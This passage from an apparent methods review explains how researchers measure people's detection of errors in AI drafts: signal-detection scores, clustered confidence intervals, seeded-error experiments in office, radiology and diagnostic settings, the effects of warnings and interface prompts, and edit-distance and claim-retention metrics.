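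The figures do fit if both rates are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, the polite group accepted about 89% of the true answers and 67% of the false ones, and the neutral group accepted about 91% and 83%. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.8 for the polite group and 0.4 for the neutral group. Politeness would then have made more difference than Pak and colleagues reported, and both groups would have been quick to believe the chatbot, although the published scores make them look slightly cautious.

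Short texts also make d′ hard to calculate. With only four planted errors in each text, some reviewers will correct all of them or none, and z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of errors and sound claims. A reviewer who changed nothing would then have a correction rate of 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 17, or 3%. Her d′ would be 0.6, although she had shown no ability to detect errors. Most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are zero, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, but an individual score based on four errors is unreliable in any case.

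### Why 160 errors are not 160 independent observations

The usual 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is 45% ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 160), or about 37% to 53%. The formula treats the 160 results as independent. But each reviewer contributed four results, and a careful reviewer is more likely than a hasty one to correct all four.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the results from one reviewer are. It is 0 if her result on one error reveals nothing about her result on the next, and 1 if every reviewer corrects either all of her errors or none. Suppose it is 0.2. A reviewer who has corrected one error then has a 56% chance of correcting another, and a reviewer who has missed one has a 36% chance. The effective number of observations is:

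160 ÷ [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2] = 160 ÷ 1.6 = 100

With an effective number of 100 errors instead of 160, the interval widens to about 35% to 55%. For a given total, the effective number falls as each reviewer checks more errors. The same 160 errors would have an effective number of only 57 if 16 reviewers had each checked ten, and the full 160 if 160 reviewers had each checked one. The 640 sound claims, at 16 per reviewer, would have an effective number of only 160 if they had the same correlation.

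Results also cluster by error. Suppose all 40 reviewers saw the same four errors, and 36 corrected the first, 20 the second, 12 the third and four the last. The total is still 72 and the average still 45%, but the rates for individual errors range from 90% to 10%. A different set of four errors could easily have produced an average of 25% or 70%.

If the researchers want to estimate how often reviewers catch errors in general, they have a sample of only four errors. The standard confidence interval for the average of the four catch rates is 45% plus or minus 54 percentage points, which covers nearly every possible answer. With 20 errors that varied just as much, and plenty of reviewers for each, the margin would be about 16 points. Adding thousands of reviewers for the same four errors would not narrow it. The researchers can prepare several versions of the summary with different errors,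 so that each reviewer still sees only four.

To account for both kinds of clustering, researchers can fit a model with random effects for reviewers and for errors:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = average + reviewer's skill + error's ease

Here p is the chance that a given reviewer corrects a given error. The researchers assume that skill and ease each vary around zero on a bell curve, and they estimate how wide each curve is. An interval from this model allows for another experiment having different reviewers and errors. With only four errors, the estimate of how much ease varies will be very rough, so the model is no substitute for planting more errors.

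*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for using multilevel models. Researchers fit the model to sound claims as well as false ones. In the model, z(chance of changing the claim) is d′/2 − c for a false claim and −d′/2 − c for a sound one. Each reviewer can have her own d′ and c, which the model pulls towards the group average when she has few results. A reviewer who corrected all four planted errors then gets a high d′ instead of an infinite one.

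The choice of analysis can change the findings. Ghosh and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt shown to people before they made a final judgement of an AI draft. When they pooled all the judgements, the group asked to identify assumptions in the AI's plan was the most accurate. When they fitted a model with random effects for participants, the same group was the least accurate, with 0.45 times the odds of an accurate judgement that people without a prompt had. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two results as consistent.

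The two analyses may disagree only because the model was predicting inaccurate judgements rather than accurate ones. That mistake would also explain why the model shows people being more accurate on drafts with errors than on clean ones, the reverse of the pooled finding. Either way, the model had no random effect for errors, and the three planted errors were each of a different type. Ghosh and colleagues make no claims about which types are easier to detect.

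### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

If a text has natural errors as well as planted ones, researchers can borrow the software testers' method and estimate how many natural errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they plant 20 errors in a batch of AI summaries. Reviewers find ten of them, along with six natural errors that the researchers then confirm against the source. The reviewers found half of the planted errors, so the researchers assume that they found half of the natural ones too:

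natural errors ≈ 6 × 20 ÷ 10 = 12

About six would then remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough even if the assumption is right. Finding ten of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 30% to 70%, so the number of natural errors could be between about nine and 20.

The assumption that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones is often doubtful. If natural errors were half as easy to find, the reviewers would have found only a quarter of them, and there would be 24. Planted errors may be easier to find because their wording is awkward, or because the researchers mostly altered figures, while the model's own mistakes were mostly omissions.

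If planted and natural errors differ in their mix of types, researchers can partly correct for this by estimating the number of natural errors of each type separately. Suppose reviewers found nine of 15 planted altered facts (60%) and one of five planted omissions (20%). If they also found three natural altered facts and three natural omissions, the estimates would be 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 altered facts and 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 omissions. The total is 20, compared with 12 when the overall rate of 50% is applied to all six, though an omission rate based on five planted errors is very uncertain.

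The best test is to have experts check every claim in some of the summaries against the source, with no time limit, and look for missing facts. Researchers can then compare the shares of natural and planted errors that ordinary reviewers found. If the shares are similar, the researchers have some grounds for using the estimate on the remaining summaries.

A test that takes less effort has two reviewers work separately. If each finds six natural errors and three are the same, each has found half of the other's errors, which again suggests 12 in total. But both reviewers are likely to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, so this method tends to underestimate the total. If its estimate is well above the seeding estimate, the planted errors were probably too easy to catch.

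### Why people miss rare errors

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, report that people tend to miss rare objects even when they know these may appear, citing visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues and by Mitroff and Biggs. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional events, has similarly found that quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes. They can still tell faulty items from good ones, but they become more reluctant to call an item faulty.

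A reviewer has reason to be more reluctant to correct claims when errors are rare. Suppose her d′ is 1.5 and she wants as few false claims as possible in the final text. If one claim in five is false, as in the worked example, her best criterion has her correcting about 44% of the errors. If one claim in 50 is false, her best criterion is so strict that she corrects only about 4%, because nearly every claim that looks suspicious to her is true.

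Real reviewers don't adjust so precisely, and they can open the source instead of relying on suspicion. But checking takes time, and someone who has looked up 30 claims and found them all correct has good reason to stop. A reviewer might still keep checking if a missed error could do serious harm, for example in a prescription.

The correction rate is likely to be higher in a text where a fifth of the claims are false than at work, where false claims are much rarer. Sensitivity should carry over to work better, since in theory it stays the same when only the criterion moves. But it will also fall if reviewers who rarely find errors stop reading closely.

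### What happens when people know to look

Telling reviewers that a text contains errors raises detection. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients during routine reading, a detection rate of 65%. Two radiologists whom the researchers had told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, or 93%.

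Kates and colleagues inserted an out-of-place sentence into reports, either a normal eye examination or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Only 22% of physicians noted the eye examination, while 75% noted the television quotation. In a pilot, people who had read the reports without knowing about the insertion found it readily when asked to look for it. Any figure for how well people catch errors should therefore be reported with what the researchers told them. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, asked for feedback on every draft and offered a bonus for good feedback, which probably made their participants more alert than people reading a draft at work.

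Some of the gain may come from a lower criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent. If an instruction to hunt for errors lowered the criterion in the worked example from 0.9 to 0, corrections would rise from 45% to 78% and false alarms from 5% to 22%. Sensitivity would not improve, but researchers could tell this only by counting false alarms.

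Expectation affects what people notice as well as what they are willing to report. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, and 20 of them did not report a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Finding one planted error can prompt a reader to look for others, just as an instruction would. Hults and colleagues argue that once someone has noticed one unexpected object, later ones no longer test whether that person notices unexpected things, because they now know to look. But someone who has found one problem may also stop searching, as radiologists sometimes do after finding a first lesion. Researchers who want to know how often people notice errors unprompted should therefore score the first planted error in each text separately.

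## What planted-error experiments have found in writing, analysis and medicine

Few researchers have given people AI text with known errors and counted how many errors got through, and most of their experiments are small. In some, participants edited or commented on a draft, and in others they solved a problem with AI advice. The share of wrong material that got through ranges from about one in eight to four in five, and much of that spread may come from differences in the errors and tasks.

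### Support-desk answers

The support-desk experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, first posted in 2024, used Flan-T5-XXL, which Google released in 2022, and a version of it that the researchers had trained further for this kind of conversation. Both models are now several generations old. The 34 participants worked for a large multinational company, about a quarter of them in human resources. In each of eight tasks, they saw a company policy document averaging 555 words, a conversation ending with an employee's question, and the model's proposed answer. They could submit the answer unchanged, edit it or write their own. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to check its answer against the document.

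The researchers picked four sound answers and four hallucinations from the model's answers in 302 conversations, rather than writing the errors themselves. They looked for hallucinations that fitted the question well but had no support in the document, because these are hard to spot. In one, the model told an employee they could use the company credit card for a hotel on a personal trip, when the policy required a personal card.

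Participants used the AI's text in 91.6% of their answers when it was sound and in 13.3% when it was hallucinated. An answer counted as using the AI's text if it included any part of it, even a phrase or an idea. By this measure, people given a short document and a warning to check it caught most of the errors.

Participants who used hallucinated text handled it in five ways. Some copied it exactly, some changed a word or two, some cut part of it, and some kept it and added material from the document that did not correct it. Others kept all of it and added the correct answer, so one reply about the hotel approved the company card and then told the customer to pay with a personal one. A scorer who looked only for the right answer would count that reply as a correction, while one who looked for the false claim would count it as a miss.

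The software also recorded clicks on a button that copied the AI's text. Of the 142 answers that used the text, 45 came from people who had not clicked the button. One participant first wrote that the information was not available, then saw the AI's wrong answer and submitted a close paraphrase of it.

Raters who did not know the conditions answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was accurate and whether it left out key information. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's answer was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated. Overreliance can explain only part of this 1.43-point difference. Even if every reply that used hallucinated text had scored zero, and all the others had matched the average for sound tasks, the average would have fallen by only 0.77 (13.3% of 5.77).

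The rest of the drop must come from people who did not use the hallucinated text but still wrote poorer replies. They had no sound draft to copy, and their questions may also have been harder, because the sound and hallucinated answers came from different tasks. In one of the hallucinated tasks, the best reply was that the document did not say how much maternity leave the employee would get. In another, the best reply was that half a day off did not count as a leave of absence. The model may have hallucinated because these questions were tricky, as they would have been for people too.

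People who ignored a sound AI answer often pasted long passages from the document instead, so their replies were accurate but full of irrelevant material. Ashktorab and colleagues counted 19 of the 34 participants as underreliers and found that most of them wrote replies nearly as good as those of people who relied on the AI appropriately. That count does not fit the 91.6% use rate, which means participants ignored a sound answer only about 11 times in the whole experiment, too few for 19 people to have each done so once. This makes the comparison between types of people unreliable but does not affect the two use rates.

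### Plans, analyses and summaries

Ghosh and colleagues used longer texts and planted errors of approach instead of fact. Their 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States in summer 2025, reviewed five pieces of work. For each one, GPT-4o had produced a plan listing the steps it would take and a draft that followed the plan. The researchers put the errors in the plans and made sure the drafts carried them over.

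| Task | Source | AI draft | Error in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | 22 words | 45 words | none |
| Analyse reviews of a productivity app | 971 words | 521 words | one wrong step |
| Write a persuasive essay from a source | 944 words | 651 words | none |
| Reorganise council meeting minutes | 592 words | 510 words | an essential step missing |
| Summarise a news article | 465 words | 118 words | irrelevant steps added |

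Participants first judged how ready the draft was. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to continue. Everyone then judged the draft again and wrote feedback on it.

People who answered the assumptions question accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The gap between these groups was the only significant difference and, judging by the effect size, was no more than about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the assumptions question may have helped or the what-if question may have hurt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing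 overreliance, but the comparison with the control group doesn't support that conclusion. It is also hard to reconcile with their adjusted analysis, which ranked the assumptions group as the least accurate.

Rejecting either of the two clean drafts was a false alarm. The control group did this most often and the assumptions group least often, but the differences were again not significant. There was no sign that having to think about the plan made people suspicious of every draft.

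Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Seven of them opened the source only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The questions then prompted people to go back to it. One participant skimmed the analysis of the app reviews and did not know where to start checking. When the question about assumptions appeared, they returned to one step of the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that was not in the source.

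Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having people check an AI-made data analysis, but the reviews were text and the planted error was in the method. A wrong calculation would be a different test. If a model worked out the rise in night-bus passengers from the wrong months, its analysis might be consistent throughout, and a reviewer could find the mistake only by redoing the calculation from the ticket data. Participants in the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate include management consultants and medical students, but no intelligence or defence analysts.

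### Radiology reports and clinical notes

Radiology suits the method because radiologists review a draft with its source, the scan, open on the screen. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one qualified radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader wrote half of their reports from an AI draft and half from the standard template for a normal scan, which radiologists edit wherever they find something abnormal. GPT-4 made the drafts by adding the findings from the original reports to the template. For half of the scans, the researchers also had it introduce one to three errors, such as inventing or omitting a finding.

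An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports averaged 0.27 errors with an AI draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, though one of the three readers saved almost no time.

The flawed drafts did not make the reports worse, which is reassuring, but the error count does not measure how many planted errors the readers caught. It includes the readers' own mistakes and leaves out harmless planted errors. The 30 reports written from AI drafts contained eight counted errors. If the flawed drafts held about 30 planted errors in total, and 29% of them were significant, as Corbière and colleagues found, the readers would have faced about nine significant planted errors. The eight errors in the reports could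 include nearly all of those nine, or they could all be the readers' own mistakes.

The drafts also gave readers most of the correct findings from the original reports, which would have kept them from overlooking some abnormalities. That benefit could hide harm from the planted errors. Acosta and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and call for a larger trial with drafts from a real system. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

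Radiologists who only have to find errors in a report catch most of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a study by Gertz and colleagues of 200 reports containing planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, less senior radiologists and trainees caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The fastest person took 25 seconds per report, which is enough time to proofread the text but probably too short to interpret a scan. Someone checking only the text would miss an error that reads naturally and contradicts only the image.

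There is less evidence on the notes produced by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's record of it. *From authoring to editing*, an article about teaching trainee doctors to use scribes, points out that published studies have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. Deschepper's discharge-letter study could not measure this either, because it had no list of known errors to score the clinicians against.

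*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, gives an older and more encouraging figure. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The software made these errors itself, so they were not planted. They were also easier to notice than a language model's mistakes, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, while a language model's mistakes usually make sense. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to identify.

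*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* planted errors in the consultation itself, before the AI wrote its note. Medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English, in which the interpreter made 20 scripted errors, and two AI scribes wrote notes from the recordings. The researchers checked which errors reached the notes. No clinician reviewed the notes, so the study does not measure detection. But review may not stop this kind of error, because a doctor who speaks no Spanish would have heard the same mistranslation as the scribe, and the note would match her memory of the conversation.

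### Doctors consulting flawed diagnoses

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the plan for a randomised trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult an AI. They wanted the planted errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but detectable by a trained doctor. The trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

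Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Twenty-two doctors could consult GPT-4o's own recommendations, which had no errors. The other 22 could consult recommendations into which the researchers had put deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Both groups could also use their ordinary reference sources. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

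*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while doctors with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

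Those averages cover all six cases, but the errors were in only three of them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed recommendations made the right first choice in about 62% of the cases with errors:

(2 × 76.1%) − 90.5% = 61.7%

On that assumption, a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases where it appeared, though most first choices were still right. Doctors who never looked at the AI's answer could not have been misled by it, so if they were 30% of the group, the drop among those who did look would be about 41 points.

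The comparison group had sound advice on every case, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If doctors working alone would have made the right first choice 65% of the time, good advice raised their accuracy by about 25 points and bad advice lowered it by only three. If they would have been right 85% of the time, good advice raised their accuracy by about five points and bad advice lowered it by about 23. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities because no group worked without the AI. It does show how much worse flawed advice is than perfect advice, which is useful to a hospital deciding how much to spend on reducing a model's errors.

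*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice did far more damage. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked on a standard scale, rather than editing a draft, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

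Some of this effect may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label.

### What warnings, sources, prompts and training changed

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one of the studies, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with or without its standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how the students responded to the advice. Such a warning applies equally to every sentence in a draft, so it doesn't help the reader decide which claims to check first.

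More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told participants what kinds of cases an AI system tended to fail on, and this helped them identify its errors in three tasks. For the night-bus summary, the equivalent would be a note that the model often gets percentages wrong and leaves out funding dates. The analyst would then know to look up claim 7 and to search the evaluation for the grant, but she might pay less attention to types of error the note didn't mention.

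Links to sources make answers easier to check. In an experiment on answering factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

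A source link helps only if it leads to the passage that confirms or refutes the claim. One version of the support-desk software coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the AI's answer. Several participants liked it, but others complained that it nearly always coloured the wrong part. This problem is predictable when the AI hallucinates. If a summary wrongly claimed that the evaluators had asked for more night staff, the closest sentence in the source would be the one in which the drivers' union asked for them. A reader who saw the matching words coloured might take the claim as confirmed. An omission has no sentence in the summary to link from. Similarly, the software in the radiology pilot highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, but could not highlight a missing one.

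Explanations may be more useful to experts. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice with its natural errors left in. Some saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and some saw step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. A radiologist can check each step against the image and notice where the reasoning goes wrong, whereas someone answering factual questions on an unfamiliar subject has little to check the reasoning against. This is only a plausible explanation for why the two experiments had different results, because they also differ in many other ways.

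Cognitive forcing functions are steps in an interface that make people think before they accept an AI's output. They have worked well for single decisions. Buçinca and colleagues found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Results for longer texts are weaker. Besides the colouring, Ashktorab and colleagues tried making people write their own answer before seeing the AI's, and making them read the document before seeing the question. None of the three significantly improved the replies to tasks with hallucinations or changed how often people used hallucinated text.

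An effect was hard to find in that experiment because only 11 or 12 people, on average, tried each method. People also used hallucinated text in only 13.3% of replies overall, which left little overreliance to remove. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the methods would fail where people accept most of what the AI writes.

People who are forced to think harder in some tasks may try to save effort in others. Participants who had to write their own answers in some tasks used the AI's text in 61% of their other tasks. Participants whose software coloured the document in some tasks used the AI's text in 42% of the tasks without colouring. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people leaned on the AI once the extra work was gone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant and may be due to chance. One participant said it is always easier to edit someone's work than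 to start from scratch.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the questions about the plan did not significantly increase participants' overall reported workload, though answering both questions felt more demanding than answering the assumptions question alone. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but this combination did not significantly reduce the number of flawed drafts they accepted. An organisation that chose its safeguards by asking staff what they found helpful might therefore choose ineffective ones.

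None of these experiments properly tests whether training helps. Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Testing this would require giving the course to a randomly chosen half of the doctors and then showing all of them the same flawed recommendations.

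*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that did compare doctors with and without an intervention. All 72 doctors had AI training. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

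The traffic light did some of the checking for the doctors, so the gain depends on how well the three models could tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. Planted errors may make this unusually easy, because when a researcher alters a good recommendation, the result is a mistake that other models would probably not make and would therefore rate low. In ordinary use, several models can make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar text, and the light would then be green. Testing the cues on natural errors would show how much of the gain remains. The doctors also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their effects cannot be separated.

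Few of the experiments measured how many needless corrections an intervention caused. Ghosh and colleagues included clean drafts, so they could measure a false-alarm rate. Both medical trials scored cases with sound and flawed recommendations together, so an intervention that made doctors reject good advice would show up only as a smaller overall gain. When errors are rare, an intervention can spoil more claims than it repairs. In a text of 100 claims with two false ones, raising the correction rate from 45% to 55% would repair 0.2 more errors on average. If the intervention also raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, it would spoil about one more sound claim.

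### How much depends on the errors

These results depend partly on which errors the researchers chose and how hard they were to check, so they are weaker evidence than they seem of how careful different people are.

| Experiment | Wrong material that got through | What checking involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ashktorab and colleagues, office staff | 13% of replies used hallucinated text | finding a passage in a short document |
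| Gertz and colleagues, radiologists | 11% of errors for senior readers, 20% for others | proofreading a report |
| Qazi and colleagues, doctors | about 38% of first-choice diagnoses wrong, if the groups did equally well on sound cases | working through the case again |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | 55% to 80% of mammograms misrated | judging the image again |

The percentages measure different things, and the last two rows include mistakes that people would have made even with good advice. Still, office staff with a two-page policy document did much better than specialists with a mammogram. This is probably because the office staff had an easier way to check for errors, not because they were more vigilant. They could look up whether the policy requires employees to use a personal card, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has only her own judgement to set against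 it.

Experiments that give similar people different errors provide better evidence. The physicians in the study by Kates and colleagues noted the television quotation far more often than the out-of-place eye examination. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the accuracy of people's feedback differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but between only one pair of groups. The text or the error apparently mattered more than the prompt. Their effects can't be separated, because each type of error appeared in only one text and participants did the tasks in the same order.

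*ReXErr* (2024), which describes a way of generating errors for radiology reports, gives a similar ranking from earlier research. References to a previous scan that never took place are fairly easy to detect, while false findings and omissions often go unnoticed. The mix of error types can therefore change the average detection rate considerably. Reviewers who catch 95% of spelling mistakes and 65% of omissions would score 80% on a test with equal numbers of each and about 88% on a test with three spelling mistakes for every omission. That difference is nearly as large as the one between the senior radiologists and their colleagues, even though the reviewers are the same.

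Results also depend on which errors researchers choose within a type. Ashktorab and colleagues looked for plausible hallucinations but took them from a model much weaker than current ones, whose mistakes may have been easier to catch. Qazi and colleagues required errors that a trained doctor could identify. The gap between their two groups would probably have been wider with errors that only a specialist would recognise, and narrower with cruder ones. The 14-point loss in the first trial and the 7.6-point gain in the second are hard to compare because the trials used different models and different doctors, so they are not evidence that the traffic light recovers about half of the loss.

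Differences between people are more convincing when everyone faced the same errors. The senior radiologists in the study by Gertz and colleagues caught nine percentage points more of the errors than the others did in the same set of reports. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the right rating when the suggestion they saw was wrong. The size of the gap still depends on the material, because experience helps most with errors that take experience to recognise. A test made up of spelling mistakes would show little difference between trainees and professors.

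## How editing and retained text are measured

Most AI drafts at work contain no planted errors for researchers to count, but many leave a record of how people edited them. If an organisation saves both the AI's draft and the version that someone sent out, a researcher can compare the two and measure the retained text, meaning the part of the draft that was kept. This takes little effort and doesn't require a list of errors. It measures how much people relied on the draft, but researchers need a separate check to show whether they were right to.

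### Comparing the first and last versions

The simplest measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which covers AI rewrites of contributions to citizen consultations, counts these changes in characters. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) counts them in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Counts in whole words are easier to interpret. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the draft gives an edit rate.

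Edit rates come from machine translation, where people correct a machine's output, a job called post-editing. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper on grammar-correction tools, traces the standard measure, translation edit rate, to work by Snover and colleagues in 2006. In the version used for post-editing, researchers divide the number of edits by the length of the corrected translation. They count moving a phrase as one edit, whereas plain edit distance counts it as deleting every word and typing it again. If an analyst moved a 30-word paragraph from the end of a summary to the beginning, that would be one edit under translation edit rate and up to 60 under plain edit distance.

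The choice of denominator matters when people cut a lot of text. If the analyst shortened the 300-word summary to 100 words by deleting sentences, the 200 deleted words would equal 67% of the draft but 200% of the final text.

Other measures count what the two texts share.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Word edit rate | words inserted, deleted or substituted ÷ words in the draft | whether a change affects the meaning |
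| ROUGE-1 recall | draft words that reappear in the final text ÷ words in the draft | word order, and anything the writer added |
| Jaccard similarity | different words found in both texts ÷ different words found in either | word order, and how often a word occurs |
| Embedding similarity | (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b) | small changes that reverse or falsify a statement |

ROUGE was designed to compare an automatic summary with one written by a person. To measure retention, researchers use the AI draft in place of the human summary. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that appear in both texts, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with or without gaps.

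Measures that ignore word order can miss errors. "The drivers' union briefed the evaluators" and "The evaluators briefed the drivers' union" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 and Jaccard similarity both give a perfect score. Jaccard similarity also falls when people add material. If a draft uses 80 different words, and the analyst keeps all of them and adds 120 new ones, the score is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4.

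Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings. A language model converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers (a and b in the formula), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERTScore works similarly but word by word, matching each word in one text with the closest word in the other and averaging the similarities.

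### A small correction and a large rewording

For example, a source might say two convoys left a depot on 14 March, while the AI draft has the 11-word sentence "The report says two convoys left the depot on 4 March". One analyst changes three words for style and submits "The document states two convoys departed the depot on 4 March". Another looks up the date and changes "4" to "14".

| Measure | Three words changed, wrong date kept | Date corrected |
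|---|---|---|
| Word edit rate | 3 ÷ 11 = 27% | 1 ÷ 11 = 9% |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 8 ÷ 11 = 73% | 10 ÷ 11 = 91% |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 ÷ 13 = 54% | 9 ÷ 11 = 82% |

By every measure, the first analyst seems to have relied less on the draft, but she kept the error. The second analyst's correction would change one word of a 300-word summary, or about 0.3%.

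The way software identifies words can hide the correction completely. When Welzel and Vincent calculated Jaccard similarity, their program counted only letters and apostrophes as parts of words. It would have skipped both "4" and "14" and scored the corrected sentence as identical to the draft. That did little harm in their short-story experiment, but it would matter in a summary full of figures.

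*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples for other measures. Changing "competitive" to "state-of-the-art" in an eight-word sentence about an algorithm greatly strengthens the claim, but the ROUGE score hardly changes because seven of the eight words still match. BERTScore gives a high score to a pair of sentences with cause and effect reversed, one saying that an improvement enables a model to grow and the other that the growth caused the improvement. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are good at recognising that two texts share a topic, and a false summary usually has the same topic as a true one.

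A high score for similarity in meaning is weak evidence that the facts have stayed the same. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) had models correct translations either segment by segment or with the whole document. For one model, the edit rates of the two methods differed by up to 48 points, while a score based on meaning changed little. The paper concludes that most of the edits were rephrasings. That is plausible, but a few altered dates would probably not have changed the score much either.

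Edit distance is also only a rough measure of effort. Researchers who study post-editing distinguish technical effort (the changes made), temporal effort (the time taken) and cognitive effort (the thinking required). Correcting the convoy date takes two keystrokes but might require ten minutes of checking the source. Fang and colleagues compared edit distance with editing time, using logs of people who had edited suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with editing time, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in time. Their own measure, which uses a language model to give more weight to edits that seem harder, had a correlation of 0.69 and accounted for just under half.

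### Counting claims instead of words

To find out which facts survived, researchers can compare claims. They split the draft into claims, look for each one in the final text and give it one of three labels:

- kept, if the final text says the same thing, even in different words
- altered, if the final text changes a number, name, date, source or degree of certainty
- dropped, if the final text does not mention it

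By this method, the first analyst kept the convoy claim and the second altered it. Researchers should also list claims in the final text that have no match in the draft, because the person added them.

The results depend on how finely researchers split the draft into claims. If the convoy sentence counts as one claim, the second analyst kept none of it. If it counts as two, that two convoys left the depot and that they left on 4 March, she kept half. Researchers should therefore split the draft before they see any final texts and use the same list of claims for everyone who worked from it.

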